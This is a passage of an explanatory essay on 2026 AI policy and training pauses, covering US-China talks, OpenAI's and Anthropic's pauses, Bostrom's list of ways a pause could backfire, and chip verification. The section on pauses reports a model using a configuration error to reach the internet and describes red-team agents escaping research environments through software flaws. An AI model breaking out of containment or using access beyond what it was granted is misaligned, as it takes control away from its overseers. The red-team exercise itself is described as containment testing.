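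Later in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Bessent said that when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Trump said they had also agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms (TVN24, *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*).

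The military agreement limits how armies use AI but doesn't limit the power of the AI that companies build. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that the chip scandal had probably made safety talks less likely. China is willing to negotiate, which Andreessen's essay doesn't consider, but nothing China has agreed to shows that it would slow its AI development.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses so far have been short. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported. In September it stopped training its most capable models because one had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

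OpenAI used the 11 days of the second pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in the software and several ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI then closed. This was a good use of the time, and it is some evidence for Bostrom's view that researchers can learn quickly once they have the actual system to study. But it mainly improved containment, and did much less to change what models try to do when they find a way out.

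Anthropic's delay is longer but less complete. UA.News reports that the company moved the main training of its next model from November to January, although no accident had happened, and that smaller experiments continued. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The company had raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest share sale in history. Its shares rose more than 10% on the day he announced the delay, recovering from a fall the week before. Investors evidently didn't panic, but one day's trading can't show what the delay will cost.

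Lifland estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If it postpones cures by the same amount, the figures in the example of a year's delay imply about 21,000 additional deaths, compared with roughly 360,000 if cures arrived a full six weeks later. But two or three days would also give researchers very little extra time to make AI safer.

### The American government's refusal

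Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have now asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Yet Congress had passed no new laws on the subject by 30 November, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan notes. The companies had only signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that America opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules, according to CNA. His government restricts China's access to chips and largely leaves American companies to restrain themselves.

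David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argued that big laboratories could afford the fixed costs of audits but businesses with many small custom models could not. Congress could address this objection, and Andreessen's own worry about capture, by exempting small developers. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so a safety law is now more likely, though Trump could veto it.

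### How a pause could do more harm than good

Even people who want more time might choose a bad way to get it. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. They fall into a few groups:

- A pause could come too early. People would decide that it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it more.
- Badly written rules could produce what he calls "safety theater", with companies filling in forms instead of reducing the danger.
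- The work could continue in secret, in less cooperative countries or in military programmes, where developers would focus more on weapons and outsiders could see less.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI would leap ahead when the pause ended. People would have had no chance to learn from the models in between.
- Enforcement could require a powerful system of control, and countries could come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
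- Governments could keep extending a temporary pause until it became a permanent ban.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these risks, and no single pause would carry all of them. For example, a short pause just before a dangerous step is unlikely to become a permanent ban, and a treaty with no end date can't expire too soon. Racing could also cause some of these harms, including military control of AI. Bostrom accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign might have good effects, such as more money for safety research.

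The risk of a sudden leap depends heavily on the length of the pause. If computing prices keep halving every two and a half years, the fourfold leap after a five-year pause shrinks to almost nothing after the 90-day wait that Amodei proposes. The same budget would then buy only

2 to the power (90/913) ≈ 1.07

times as much, or about 7% more. Better algorithms would add to both figures, but the leap after 90 days would still be small.

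The danger that work will move elsewhere is harder to avoid. Fudan University in Shanghai has published an account of a proposal for leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, provided they could verify one another's compliance. According to the account, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Verification would help prevent cheating, but it would also require some of the control that Bostrom fears. Inspectors who counted chips in large data centres would have far less power over ordinary people than a government that monitored every computer, but their inspections would work only while dangerous models needed such centres.
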